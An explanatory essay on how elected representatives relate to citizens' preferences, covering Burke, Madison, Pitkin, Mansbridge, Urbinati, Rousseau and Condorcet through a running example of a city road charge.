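# How Elected Institutions Represent Citizens' Preferences, and Why They Do So Imperfectly

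## Preferences, votes and elected representatives

Political representation means that some people speak, decide or act in public affairs on behalf of others. In modern democracies, the most familiar representatives are members of parliaments and councils, presidents and mayors, whom citizens choose by voting. Scholars have never agreed on a definition of representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the common starting point is the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 definition, that to represent is to "make present again".

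The institutions of representative government have changed much less than the theory. According to Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999), in the *Introduction* to *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, their basic structure has hardly changed since the end of the eighteenth century. Voters choose those who govern in recurring elections. Between elections, citizens may criticise and demand whatever they like, but they cannot give the government legally binding instructions. The founders of representative government expected this structure to make governments act in the people's interest, but did not know precisely why it would. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes say that they still do not know two hundred years later.

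### A dispute over a road charge

Suppose a city is debating whether to charge drivers a daily fee to enter its centre, and a nurse who lives in the city drives to a hospital there. Her *preference* is her ranking of the options: she may prefer free entry to a small charge, and a small charge to a large one. Her *interest* is what is good for her, whether or not she now wants it. If the charge reduced traffic enough to save her forty minutes a day, it might well be in her interest even though she opposes it. Her *judgment* is her considered view of what the city should do, which she can defend to other people and revise in light of their replies. She could judge that the city should introduce the charge and spend the money on night buses, and still prefer free entry for herself.

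Manin and his co-authors explain that people's preferences over policies come from their interests and values, together with their beliefs about which policies lead to which outcomes. People use their interests and values to rate outcomes, such as clean air or a short drive. The nurse may therefore oppose the charge only because she believes it will not reduce traffic, and a convincing study could reverse her preference without changing her interests. A councillor who knows only that she opposes the charge cannot tell whether she dislikes the likely result or is mistaken about what it will be.

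How citizens' interests relate to one another also matters. Sometimes all citizens want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. Sometimes each person, acting alone, does what leaves everyone worse off. In Manin and colleagues' example, each person would rather skip a slightly risky vaccination if enough others have it, so nobody has it and the disease spreads, yet all of them would vote to make it compulsory. Traffic looks partly like this, since each driver gains by driving but all of them then sit in the jam. But some interests in the dispute conflict directly. A driver who cannot afford the fee loses if the city adopts it, and residents beside the main road lose if it does not. By Manin and colleagues' definition, a government that serves a majority at a minority's expense in such a conflict is still representative.

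The council gets its right to decide through *authorization*, the procedure, usually an election, that gives a representative the right to act for others. *Accountability* means that representatives must explain their actions to the people they represent, who can sanction or remove them. *A New Ecology of Democratic Representation* (Castiglione and Warren, 2013) describes both as relations between a representative X, a constituency Y and some good Z. In the city, X is a councillor, Y is her ward and Z could be the state of the roads. Under authorization, Y selects or directs X with regard to Z. Under accountability, X must explain to Y what X did about Z, and Y can sanction X. Authorization alone sets no standard for how well the councillor does her job. She is equally entitled to her seat whether she acts as a *delegate*, who follows the ward's wishes, or as a *trustee*, who follows her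 own view of what is best.

*Congruence* is a match between policy and majority opinion at one time, as when 60 per cent of residents want the charge and the city has one. *Responsiveness* is the degree to which representatives or policy follow what citizens want, and change when it changes. A city's policy can be congruent without being responsive. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want* (Bagg 2026) lists several ways this can happen: voters may simply have elected people who resemble them, residents may have come to support a policy after the council adopted it, they may have taken their opinion from politicians, or some outside force may have shaped both opinion and policy. Even reliable congruence would not make a system democratic. Powell (2004) points out that a benevolent dictatorship is not a representative democracy, because democracy also requires institutions,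 above all free elections, that keep connecting policy to what citizens want.

### What a vote records

The road charge will be one of several issues at the next election. Suppose there are ten, each with a yes-or-no answer, including the charge, a tram line and longer library hours. A resident can combine the answers in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways, and two competing parties offer two of those combinations. If the parties take opposite sides on all ten issues, 912 of the combinations (89 per cent) differ from both platforms on at least three issues, and 252 agree with each party on exactly five. The share of real voters who fit neither party well should be smaller, because opinions probably cluster and parties write their platforms with the clusters in mind. Voters still cannot use the ballot to show which of their chosen party's positions they disagree with.

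Voters have even less say on topics where the parties agree. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) models voters who choose between two parties by counting the topics on which they agree with each. In that model, a topic on which the parties share a position does not affect the choice. If both parties back the road charge, a resident who detests it cannot oppose it by voting for either.

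Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, makes a similar point, noting that one choice among eight candidates every four years conveys three bits of information. A choice between two parties conveys one bit, and the ten answers would take ten bits.

A ballot also doesn't record how much each issue matters to the voter. The nurse would pay the charge five days a week, while a retired neighbour who never drives mildly favours it. Their votes count the same, and either may have chosen a candidate because of schools policy instead.

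Vote counts also do not reveal why people voted as they did, although winners regularly claim to know. Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, argues against the claim that a president's victory is a mandate for the president's policies. He accepts that an election gives the winner legal authority and shows whom a plurality of voters put first. Proponents of the mandate also assume that a clear majority chose the winner because they preferred his policies and want him to pursue them, and conclude that his policies ought to prevail when Congress disagrees. Dahl notes that this assumption might be false, in which case the conclusion fails too. His opening example is Ronald Reagan's victory in 1980 with 50.9 per cent of the vote, which the vice-president-elect called a mandate for peace, prosperity and much else.

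Some elections show more clearly than others whether voters support a policy. In the 1832 presidential election, the main issue was Andrew Jackson's veto of a new charter for the Bank of the United States. According to Dahl, even some of Jackson's opponents privately saw his re-election as something like popular approval of the veto. If the city's election had been mainly about the road charge, the new council could claim more support for the charge than if the election had been about ten issues. But it would have to infer that support from the campaign, because the ballots would look the same in both cases.

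### Where representation can fall short

*The Quality of Democracy* (2004) describes a chain that runs from preferences to votes, to the selection of policymakers, and then to policy, and that can fail at each link. Bagg restates seven conditions from research on the subject that must all hold for policy to respond to the public. They concern four possible points of failure: citizens' own thinking, the vote, the combining of many preferences, and the institution that decides.

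Responsiveness requires citizens to have views that are clear, reasonably stable and formed with some independence. The nurse's views on the charge may meet none of these conditions. She might favour it when a neighbour talks about clean air and oppose it when a colleague talks about fees. Or she might take her view from the party she usually supports. A council run by that party would then be following the party's own position when it followed her opinion.

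Even if the nurse has a firm preference, her vote may not reflect it. She needs to know roughly what the council has done about traffic and vote on that basis. She also has only one vote for two purposes. *Elections and Representation*, a chapter by Manin, Przeworski and Stokes in the same 1999 volume, distinguishes voting to choose the better government for the future from voting to punish or reward the present one. Suppose the nurse thinks the mayor has run the city badly, but the challenger promises the charge she opposes. She can't use one vote both to punish the mayor and to oppose the charge. The chapter argues that the two purposes also interfere with each other. If an attractive challenger can win votes however well the incumbent has performed, the incumbent has less reason to perform well.

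Even if every resident has a firm preference and votes on it, the preferences may not combine into one. Fritsch and Wattenhofer give an example with nine voters and seven topics in which a party that takes the majority side on every topic loses the election. Manin and his colleagues note that one majority can also elect a government that then serves the interests of a different majority. In such cases, a council that wants to do what "the city" wants may have more than one answer to choose from.

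Even when the result is clear, the council may not act on it. Councillors may misread opinion, lack the money or legal power to charge drivers, or have stronger reasons to please someone else. The chapter on elections gives an American example of this last problem. By its illustrative figures, a sugar subsidy costs each person $5.75 a year and brings the industry $1.5 billion. Learning about the policy would take more time and trouble than $5.75 is worth to a voter, so few voters do, while the industry has a strong reason to follow it. Sixty-one senators who supported a sugar price subsidy had received an average of $13,473 from the industry's political action committee, compared with $1,461 for the thirty-five who opposed it. These averages don't show whether the money changed votes or went to senators who already agreed. Either way, voting every few years does little to counter the industry's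 influence on an issue most voters have never heard of.

### Decisions made after the election

The council governs for years after the vote, and no platform can set out in advance what to do in every situation that might arise. Manin and colleagues reported in 1999 that national legislatures sat for an average of 3.7 years and presidents served for 3.9. A party might win the city on a promise to introduce the charge and spend the proceeds on buses, then find on taking office that its predecessor had hidden a large debt. Two years later, a fuel shortage might empty the roads anyway.

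Voters also cannot hold a government to its platform by law. The same chapter reports that no existing democracy subjects representatives to binding instructions, and that courts in several countries, including Poland, had rejected citizens' suits over broken campaign promises. It suggests that citizens might accept this because representatives should be able to learn from one another and from experts, voters may not fully trust their own judgment, and circumstances change. But this means voters can punish a broken promise only after they have lived with the effects.

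Voters may not know by then whether the government deserved it. In a small example from the paper, conditions are either good or bad, and only the government can see which. The right policy gives voters a welfare of 5 in good conditions and 3 in bad ones. A government that serves itself leaves them with 3 in good conditions and 1 in bad. No single standard for re-election works in both cases. If voters demand 5, a government in bad conditions cannot reach it whatever it does, so it serves itself and they get 1. If they demand only 3, a government in good conditions can serve itself and still win. Residents face the same problem with the new council's story about the hidden debt. The story may be true, but a council that never meant to pay for the buses would tell it too.

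The delay also raises the question of which of a voter's wishes should count, those at the election or those she comes to hold later. The nurse might oppose the charge at the election and approve of it after a year of clear roads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's work, representation is *promissory* when voters judge representatives by the promises of the last campaign, and *anticipatory* when representatives act on what they think voters will reward at the next election. A councillor who brings in the charge because she expects the nurse to change her mind fails by the promissory standard but may do well by the anticipatory one.

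Theorists have answered these difficulties with four accounts of what representation can be. The first treats representation as response, meaning that representatives should act on what citizens want. Nadia Urbinati understands it as advocacy, in which representatives argue for their constituents' causes while using their own judgment, and citizens continue to judge them between elections. Constructivists, of whom Michael Saward is the best known, hold that representation helps to form the preferences, interests and groups it claims to represent. Sceptics hold that there is no collective preference to represent, only individual preferences and a rule for counting votes.

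## Representation as response to what citizens want

The simplest way to judge an elected representative is by whether she acts on what her constituents want. Most political theorists think this standard is too simple, but it is hard to explain why without giving representatives permission to ignore voters.

### The case for following citizens' wishes

Part of the case rests on equality. Castiglione and Warren argue that because each person's life is an end in itself, everyone whom a decision may affect should have an equal opportunity to influence it. Suppose sixty of every hundred residents oppose the road charge, and the council adopts it anyway because nine councillors think it wise. The residents had equal votes in choosing the councillors, but the nine councillors' opinions outweighed theirs in this decision.

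The rest of the case is that responsiveness protects citizens against rulers who claim to know better. Landwehr and Schäfer (2023), in *The Promise of Representative Democracy*, call autonomy the key promise of democratic government: the people bound by the laws are ultimately the ones who make them. They also describe a version from republican theorists such as Philip Pettit, in which citizens must jointly control the government well enough that it cannot interfere arbitrarily in their lives. A representative who may set aside people's wishes whenever she thinks she knows better escapes much of this control. A councillor who tells the nurse that the charge will be good for her in the long run may have studied the traffic figures, or a tram company may have paid her to say so. The nurse would hear the same words in both cases. If the councillor has to follow the nurse's wishes, she cannot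 use this claim to override them. The drawback is that an honest and well-informed councillor must sometimes adopt the worse policy.

The argument from autonomy is harder to make when residents disagree, because the council can then follow some people's wishes only by overriding others'. Landwehr and Schäfer note that social contract theorists avoid this conflict by imagining unanimous decisions, in which everyone has a veto, and that majority decisions need further justification. That justification must come from equality. If each person's wish counts the same, the council should do what the larger number want.

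### Madison and Burke

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate position most strongly with James Madison, one of the framers of the United States constitution. Madison described representative government as the delegation of government to a few citizens whom the rest elect. He did not want to rely on the wisdom of representatives because, he warned, "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". In a large and varied population, he thought, representatives who answered to many different preferences would partly protect the country against any one faction. His argument concerns the whole system and doesn't require any single member to obey instructions.

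Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee position in 1774, just after Bristol elected him to the House of Commons. He had previously represented Wendover, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and voted as he wished, according to the editor's introduction to Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. But in Bristol, Burke won one of the two seats only after a close contest. The other winner, Henry Cruger, had just told the crowd that constituents should be able to give their members binding instructions.

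Burke conceded in his reply that a representative should give his constituents' wishes great weight and always put their interest before his own. He also said their will should prevail if governing were only a matter of will. But he thought that making laws required reason and judgment, and he asked what sort of reason it could be "in which the determination precedes the discussion". Under binding instructions, representatives would hear the arguments, but constituents perhaps three hundred miles away would make the decision. Burke thought a representative who gave up his judgment to his constituents' opinion would be betraying them.

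He also argued that Parliament was the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests. If Bristol wanted something plainly opposed to the good of the rest of the country, he said, its members should be as unwilling as any others to pursue it.

Burke's point about discussion is the stronger of his two arguments. If a ward meeting instructs its councillor in March to support the road charge, and engineers report in May that it would send lorries past a primary school, she must still vote as if she had never read the report. However, this is more an objection to instructions given too early than to following citizens' wishes. Residents can now read the report on the same day as the councillor, and Burke's objection does not apply to what they want after reading it. His claim about a single national interest is weaker, because some interests in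 a matter like the road charge conflict directly. Somebody then has to decide what is good for the whole, and Burke gives that job to the elected members.

Burke acted on his principles, notably over trade with Ireland. The editor suggests that he may well have been right on the issues where he defied his constituents, but by 1780 they were so discontented that he could not win, and he withdrew. His patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat, which he kept until he retired in 1794. Bristol's voters could remove a trustee they disliked from their own seat but not from the Commons, which still legislated for them.

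### Pitkin's answer

Hanna Pitkin thought that both sides were right about what "representation" means. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, she defines representing as making present again. Only someone who is absent needs to be made present, so the represented must be both present and not present. A councillor who merely passes on the ward's votes does not represent it, because a representative must really act, and with some independence. A councillor who ignores the ward also fails to represent it, because its residents must in some sense be acting through her. A councillor can meet both requirements only if there is no serious and persistent conflict between what she does and what the residents want.

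Pitkin called this a paradox and recommended keeping it. Her resolution requires a representative to act in the interest of the represented, and to do so in a way that is responsive to their wishes. The represented must also be capable of action and judgment of their own. This distinguishes a councillor from the guardian of a small child, who may act in the child's interest without asking.

Pitkin did not require representatives to act on a wish every time, because citizens' wishes need only be "potentially there and potentially relevant". When the city picks a supplier for the cameras that read number plates, the nurse probably has no opinion, and the councillor can represent her without one. But if she later learns that the cameras also record faces and objects to this, the councillor has to take her objection into account.

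When citizens' wishes conflict with their interests, a representative may go against their wishes only if she can justify it. In a passage quoted by Landwehr and Schäfer, Pitkin wrote that a representative government must respond to people's wishes "unless there are good reasons to the contrary", and that it needs institutions through which people can express those wishes. A councillor who votes for the charge when her ward opposes it has to show why, for instance by showing that it would save people like the nurse forty minutes a day. Saying that she knows more about transport than they do would not be enough. If the ward rejects her reasons on issue after issue, she is no longer representing it, however good the reasons seem to her.

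This position is better than either Madison's or Burke's on its own, but it leaves open who decides whether a reason is good enough. The councillor has a stake in the answer, and the residents can respond formally only at the next election, when they must also vote on everything else on the ballot. Pitkin also assumes that residents already have interests and wishes for a representative to respond to, and constructivists object that representatives help create them.

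### Three disputes in one

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld thinks that the debate over whether lawmakers should be delegates or trustees treats three separate questions as one. In *Representation Rethought* (2009), he distinguishes a lawmaker's aim, the source of her judgment, and her responsiveness to sanctions. She may aim at the good of everyone or only some people, rely on her own judgment or someone else's, and be affected a great deal or hardly at all by the prospect of losing her seat. Two answers to each question give eight types of representative, rather than the traditional two.

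Burke wanted a member who served the whole nation, used his own judgment and was not swayed by the threat of defeat. The textbook delegate differs from this member on all three points, but these traits can also be combined in other ways. A councillor about to retire, with no reason to fear the voters, might fight for her ward alone and decide for herself what would help it. Another might care about the whole city but defer to residents on what is good for it, because they know its streets better than she does.

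The second of these councillors reveals a gap in Burke's speech. He argued that representatives must use their own judgment because they must serve the whole country, as if constituents could speak only for their own district. But the nurse can also judge what is best for the whole city, and she may judge the charge to be best even though she would prefer free entry. A councillor could then vote against the charge in deference to her preference, or for it in deference to her judgment, and in either case truthfully claim to be doing what she wanted.

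Rehfeld's distinctions also show that a voting record doesn't reveal why a representative voted as she did. A councillor who votes the way most of her ward would like may fear losing her seat, trust her constituents' judgment, or have reached the same view independently. Only the first two reasons would lead her to change her vote if her constituents changed their minds.

### One bill and four kinds of representative

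Jane Mansbridge also asks which citizens' wishes matter and when they hold them. Her *Rethinking Representation* (2003) adds three forms of representation, which political scientists had recently observed among American legislators, to the traditional promissory one. Suppose a national parliament is voting on a bill to let any city charge drivers for entering its centre, and the nurse's district has one member there.

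Under promissory representation, the member votes against the bill, because she promised to oppose road charges and most voters agreed with her.

Under anticipatory representation, she votes for the bill because she expects drivers to like the emptier roads by the next election. Most of her constituents do not yet hold the preference she is responding to, but she can help create it, since she has two years to persuade them. It matters whether she does so with sound evidence or a misleading leaflet, and comparing her vote with her promises would not show which she used.

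Under gyroscopic representation, the member follows her own principles, common sense and idea of what is in people's interest. Perhaps she grew up beside a main road and believes that people who pollute should pay for it. She votes for the bill regardless of the polls. Her constituents' wishes mattered when they elected her, and if they knew her convictions then, they are getting roughly what they voted for.

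In surrogate representation, a member represents people outside her district. Hospital cleaners in a city two hundred miles away drive to work before the first bus, and their own member takes no interest in them. They write to the nurse's member because she used to organise cleaners for a trade union. She feels responsible for them, although they can neither re-elect nor remove her, and proposes an amendment exempting anyone whose shift starts before six.

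The same member might therefore vote against the bill, vote for it for either of two unrelated reasons, or try to amend it, depending on which preference she is responding to. Saying that she should do what citizens want does not settle which she should choose. Mansbridge regards all four forms as legitimate, although the three newer ones fail the accountability tests that theorists developed for promises. She proposes judging them across the whole system, mostly by the quality of discussion. For the cleaners, the question would be whether any member of parliament, from whatever district, speaks for them.

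This seems right but incomplete, because surrogate representation is hard to reconcile with the argument from equality. Cleaners can write letters to a member from another district, while a haulage company can send her a donation. Equal votes don't protect the cleaners here, because neither they nor the company can vote in her district.

### Choosing well and talking back

A gyroscopic representative consults only herself, which raises the worry that she might do anything. Mansbridge argued in 2009, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that voters can control such a representative by choosing her carefully. In this selection model, voters look for someone who already wants what they want for reasons of her own. They put their effort into the choice and can then monitor her less. Mansbridge contrasts this with a sanctions model, in which the representative's interests conflict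 with the voters', so voters must watch her closely, reward good behaviour and punish bad.

The selection model has an advantage during events that candidates' platforms did not cover, such as a fuel shortage. Voters then have no promise to enforce, but if they chose a member for her convictions, they can guess what she will do. Mansbridge later replaced the idea of the trustee with this model. She used two of Rehfeld's terms to describe its representatives, who rely largely on their own judgment and are relatively little affected by sanctions.

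But the selection model works only if the member's aims match the voters', and a candidate who wants the seat has a reason to pretend that they do. Mansbridge accepts that real systems always mix the two models, and proposes relying mainly on selection, with sanctions in a secondary role. She also asks representatives to explain their actions. The explanation can be one-way, as when the United States Supreme Court publishes an opinion, or two-way, with representatives and constituents questioning each other to find out whether they still agree and whether their reasons for agreeing have changed.

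Mansbridge (2017), in *Listening to One's Constituents?*, describes a close relative of this two-way version, which she calls *recursive representation*. The representative listens and takes in what people say, responds by changing her position or explaining why she won't, and then listens again. In the case of the road charge, the nurse tells her member that no bus runs when her shift ends. The member answers that exempting all hospital staff would cost too much, and offers a night bus funded by the charge. The nurse points out that the proposed route misses the estate where most of the porters live. The member changes the route, and the nurse, who opposed the charge before the meeting, may now be willing to accept it. The exchange has then partly shaped her preference, although she already needed a way to get home after work.

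Mansbridge wants this because modern states have to coerce people more and more. *Recursive Representation* (2022) describes how growing interdependence creates more free-rider problems, in which each person gains by leaving the effort to others, and how solving them requires more state coercion. The road charge is a small example. She expects people to find such coercion more legitimate if somebody has listened to them and answered. *Representation Failure* (2020) links this to a larger ideal, in which citizens make their own laws. Even a direct democracy cannot fully reach that ideal, but she thinks recursive contact brings a representative system closer to it.

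Recursive communication takes a lot of time. A member who gave each of 100,000 constituents ten minutes would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years, for the first round alone. In practice she would have to talk to a sample of them, or to organisations, and someone would have to decide whom she hears. In a lecture reported in LSE's *Recursive communication on mitigating today's crisis of legitimacy* (2017), Mansbridge said that such communication does not exist in government today and that nobody even treats it as a goal. Elsewhere she made an exception for the most active and affluent donors, who do have it. If so, extending it a little further might not make representation more equal, because it might reach only people who were already good at getting a meeting, and not the nurse and the cleaners.

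### Sabl's criticism and the best reply

Much empirical research uses a simpler standard than any of these, responsiveness to what citizens want. In *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory*, Sabl (2015) charges that empirical political scientists, especially those who study American politics, often treat responsiveness as a key indicator, perhaps the key indicator, of how good a democracy is. They often cite "democratic theory" in support, although normative theorists almost universally reject the criterion. Sabl thinks the theorists have sensible reasons, since responsiveness is not a value-neutral measure, and he does not find it very persuasive in its pure form.

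Landwehr and Schäfer set out two of the main objections to treating representation as response to what citizens want. The first, which comes from Burke, is that a government that ignores some wishes may be acting on better evidence. Some evidence suggests that citizens themselves value expertise more than responsiveness, at least in a crisis. The second, more fundamental objection is that people form their preferences about particular policies through politics, so a council that follows residents' opinion may only be following views that its own campaign shaped.

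Landwehr and Schäfer offer the best defence of responsiveness against these objections. They argue that citizens have little reason to support democracy unless they can expect representatives to respond to preferences that the citizens regard as autonomously formed. To meet the second objection, they separate people's underlying concerns from their views on particular policies. The nurse's concern about getting home safely at night comes from her life, and politicians have little influence on it. She forms her opinion of the road charge later, through argument, but it can still be her own if she had a fair chance to hear and weigh the reasons. Under the resulting standard, which they call *deliberative responsiveness*, citizens and representatives must develop informed preferences through inclusive and egalitarian discussion, decisions must respond to those preferences, and representatives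 must justify the decisions to citizens with adequate reasons. Landwehr and Schäfer consider this necessary, but not sufficient, for democracy to keep its promises.

The reply saves the idea but makes it somewhat less useful as a measure. A researcher can use a survey and the council's minutes to find out whether 60 per cent of residents wanted the charge and whether they got it. She would need much more evidence to show that the residents were well informed and that poorer districts had an equal part in the discussion. Wolkenstein and Wratil designed a framework to make recent theories of representation usable in quantitative research, including the idea that representatives and the people they represent shape their relationship together.

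Requiring proper deliberation is also politically dangerous, because a council that dislikes what residents want could always say they had not deliberated properly and use this as a new excuse to rule as if it knew better. Sabl thinks his fellow theorists should have more respect for the opinions ordinary citizens already hold, even those formed in poor conditions. Pitkin's presumption offers a way to do this. The council should act on the opinions residents hold now unless it can prove that those opinions don't deserve to count.

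Sabl also wants theorists to worry more about evidence that the median voter's opinion may have little independent effect on policy. He tells empirical scholars that such findings would be more convincing if they showed that the findings are troubling under several theories of democracy. Unequal influence is the clearest case. Suppose the council regularly did what its richer residents wanted, and poorer residents' opinions made no difference. Politicians and newspapers would have helped form both groups' opinions, so their role could not explain why only one group's opinions affected what the council did.

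## Urbinati's account: representation through judgment and advocacy

Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist at Columbia University, assigns both will and judgment to citizens. In her account, they use their will when they vote, and between elections they use their judgment to criticise, support and press the people they elected. Burke, by contrast, assigned will to Bristol's voters and judgment to their member of parliament. Urbinati developed her view partly by arguing against Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that a people with representatives was no longer sovereign.

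### Rousseau's objection

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argued that a free people must make its own laws, and that making a law is an act of will, which nobody can perform for someone else. "The will is either itself or something else; no middle ground is possible," he wrote. If a council adopts the road charge in the nurse's name, the decision is still the council's, even if she agrees with it.

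Rousseau accepted delegates but not representatives who take final decisions. Urbinati (2012), in *Rousseau on the Risks of Representing the Sovereign*, explains the distinction by comparing two kinds of contract. Under a contract of alienation, an owner gives up her property, while under a contract of service she hires an agent and stays in charge. In Rousseau's view, lawmakers who take final decisions have received the people's sovereignty as if it were property. Deputies who discuss and draft laws, and then leave the people to accept or reject them, only provide a service. He also thought representation would destroy equality, because some citizens would make the laws as well as obey them, while the rest would only obey.

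Urbinati compares Rousseau's citizens to a travel agent's customer. The customer decides to take a holiday, lists some preferences and approves one of the trips on offer. The decision is still hers, but the agent did the research and chose which trips she saw. In Rousseau's republic, the magistrates likewise notice that a law is needed, debate it and write it. Citizens then vote yes or no, ideally without having discussed it among themselves. Urbinati concludes that these magistrates, who formally decide nothing, could have more influence than elected representatives do, and that citizens could neither see nor limit this influence.

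Urbinati accepts that the will cannot be represented, but she rejects the assumption that sovereignty consists only of will. She traces this assumption to defenders of absolute monarchy such as Jean Bodin and Robert Filmer. In their theory, the king's will made the law, so he had to be present in parliament. His judges could work in his absence because they only applied existing laws. Rousseau gave the people the king's role and the delegates the role of judges and counsellors. If sovereignty also includes judging the laws, citizens who elect lawmakers keep some of it.

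Urbinati adds that direct votes express citizens' opinions badly. The nurse might want a road charge that exempts night workers, but a referendum on the charge would let her answer only yes or no. Representatives can debate several versions of the charge.

Rousseau can fairly reply that citizens who may comment on laws others enact seem to be in the position of a king's counsellors, who advised while someone else decided. Urbinati herself says that judgment, unlike will, has no formal authority. She therefore has to show that citizens' judgment can give them real power even though it binds nobody.

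### Will, judgment and the gap between them

Urbinati (2024) writes in *Facing Political Transformations in a Time of Vacillating Certainties* that political freedom consists of the power of decision, or will, and the power of opinion, or judgment. Her "judgment" includes a person's considered view and everything citizens do in public to form and express opinions, such as arguing, petitioning, protesting and organising parties. The nurse exercises her will for a few minutes every four years, when she votes, and her judgment when she writes to the local paper about the charge or helps hospital staff organise a march. The council can legally ignore both the letter and the march, but the letter may persuade other residents, and the march may make councillors worry about the next election.

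Biba, Green and McCormick, discussing Urbinati's book *Democracy Disfigured*, report that she calls this a *diarchic* conception of democracy, meaning one with two powers, and that forming opinions and forming the will must remain distinct. Urbinati wrote in 2024 that elections both separate citizens from government and connect them, and that state and society may communicate and even blend but must never merge.

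Urbinati has two main reasons for defending a gap between citizens and their government. One is that citizens need it in order to criticise decisions. In a democracy, everyone obeys laws they did not directly make, and even the winning side can be wrong. The losing side must be free to organise and try to become the next majority. If the council's decision simply were the city's opinion, the nurse's letter against it would look like an attack on the city.

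The other reason is that society is unequal. Citizens have equal votes, but some of them own factories or television stations. Speaking in 2007, Urbinati gave the example of Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian media owner who became prime minister. She called it a violation of representation that the head of a powerful private company had entered politics with his own party and his own channels. In her view, parties, parliaments and public debate should stand between private power and the law. In 2024 she made the same point about money, saying that lawmaking needs some insulation from the wealthy, though not so much that lawmakers stop hearing from society.

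Inequality is also the weakest point of her theory. Equal votes do not give the nurse and a haulage company equal voices, and the more representation depends on opinion, the more this matters. Urbinati admits this, and even calls Rousseau's mistrust of representation healthy because it draws attention to unequal voice and indirect influence. Her remedies are limits on private money in campaigns and independent, varied media. Her theory depends on these remedies, because without them citizens' judgment would largely be that of whoever could afford to broadcast.

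### Two plans from the French Revolution

Urbinati's main historical evidence that judgment can have real power is a constitution that France never used. *Condorcet's Democratic Theory of Representative Government* (Urbinati, 2004) contrasts two revolutionary leaders who both wanted elected lawmakers.

Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès based his model on the division of labour, an idea he took from Adam Smith. He thought people in a modern nation were busy with work and trade, so they should treat government as a profession and elect others to practise it. In his view, citizens had to either make the laws themselves or give up that right at once, and after the election the nation could speak only through its assembly. He summed this up by saying that authority comes from the top and confidence from the bottom.

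The Marquis de Condorcet, now better known for his mathematics of voting and a paradox often cited by sceptics about collective preference, wanted citizens to stay involved. The plan he submitted on 15 and 16 February 1793 centred on the *primary assembly*, a neighbourhood body in which citizens voted for representatives but could also meet at other times. A year's residence was enough to qualify.

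To see how the plan's procedure for challenging a law works, suppose the national assembly puts a toll on carts entering towns, and a carter in Lyon thinks the toll is unjust.

1. The toll becomes law when the representatives pass it, and the carter has to pay. But his obedience is provisional, because the vote in the national assembly does not end the matter.
2. He goes to his primary assembly, where he can read the official bulletins on the national assembly's work.
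3. He proposes a change to the law. The members discuss it together, and then each of them votes silently and in secret.
4. The proposal goes to other primary assemblies, which examine it and vote on it under the same national rules.
5. Citizens can finally revoke the law by referendum.

Only the representatives could pass ordinary laws, which was the positive power of sovereignty. Citizens held the negative power to examine, censure and revoke laws. Any citizen could also propose a constitutional amendment at any time, and a general revision every twenty years would guard against apathy. No single assembly, local or national, could claim to be the sovereign people. Urbinati compares a decision under the plan to a stone thrown into water, because each decision sets off further deliberation elsewhere.

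Condorcet meant all this to be slow. He said nobody would want a bill that one deputy had just read out to be voted on immediately and bind twenty-six million people. He relied on frequent elections, referendums and planned pauses in the assembly's debates to give people time to think again. Urbinati sees this as the practical difference between Condorcet and Rousseau, who wanted as little as possible to come between a proposal and the vote on it.

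Condorcet's contemporaries raised two serious objections. Sieyès and the Jacobin Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just, who agreed on little else, both said that so many assemblies would turn France into a federation. Condorcet responded by proposing that local bodies administer local affairs, which would keep those affairs off the national agenda. Maximilien Robespierre complained that constant meetings would disgust citizens with politics, and that the plan did not pay them for lost working time. His objection is harder to answer, because the carter loses a day's earnings whenever he attends, while a merchant can leave his clerk to mind the shop. A nurse on night shifts would have the same trouble today.

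The Convention, France's revolutionary parliament, discussed only part of the plan and soon rejected it, so the plan is not evidence that such a system would work. But it shows that at least one founder of representative government wanted citizens to have legal power over the laws between elections, and worked out how they might use it. It also provides a reply to Rousseau's rejoinder, since a carter who can help to revoke the toll is more than a counsellor. However, this reply depends on the referendum, which is itself an act of will. In the many countries where citizens cannot revoke a national law, their judgment has to take effect in another way. Urbinati's answer is that it works through representatives who take sides and the parties behind them.

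### Advocacy and representativity

In Urbinati's idea of *advocacy*, a representative is committed to her electors' cause but keeps some autonomy of judgment about how to pursue it. Similarly, a barrister must be committed to her client's case, but she decides how to argue it and may advise the client to drop a bad point. In *Representação como advocacy*, a Portuguese translation of her article on the subject, Urbinati (2000) notes that democratic theorists have never thought highly of indirect political action. They admire direct government because the same people speak and act. Urbinati thinks it is useful for an advocate to separate speaking from acting, because someone who speaks for a cause before an assembly has to give reasons that other people can accept.

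A representative differs from a barrister in two ways. A client can dismiss her barrister at any time, but a voter cannot dismiss her representative mid-term, and the representative also votes on the decisions she argues about. Urbinati (2006), in *O que torna a representação democrática?*, criticises theories that model political representation on a private contract. These theories reduce representation to authorization, so that anything a representative does within her powers counts as representing. Urbinati argues that elections alone can produce a limited and responsible government, but not a representative one, which requires citizens and representatives to keep rebuilding their relationship.

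Urbinati explained what this requires in *Is representative democracy really democratic?*, Landemore's 2007 interview with her and the political theorist Bernard Manin. She also used "advocacy" for the work of parties and associations, because they give people a voice between elections. She paired advocacy with *representativity*, which is closeness in ideas between electors and the person they elect. She said she votes for someone near her own views rather than for an expert, because she has views about which laws should change. Without this closeness, the members of an assembly would represent only themselves.

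Urbinati does not equate representativity with social resemblance. She said that a man can represent her ideas, though she also called an all-male parliament blatantly unrepresentative and suggested that parties put forward equal numbers of women and men. She was wary of choosing citizens by lot to deliberate on policy. A random sample may resemble the population, but its members' opinions will differ from the public's after they deliberate, and politicians could use such groups to bypass voters.

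Urbinati told Landemore that representatives are free to change their minds, but should not change so completely that their electors no longer recognise them. Manin replied that someone can keep her principles and still reasonably change her opinion about a party or a policy, and Urbinati accepted this. Suppose a councillor won her seat by promising cleaner air, then learns that the road charge would push lorries past a school. She can vote against the charge and propose a lorry ban, and her electors will still recognise her. They would no longer recognise her if she went on to campaign for cheaper parking in the centre.

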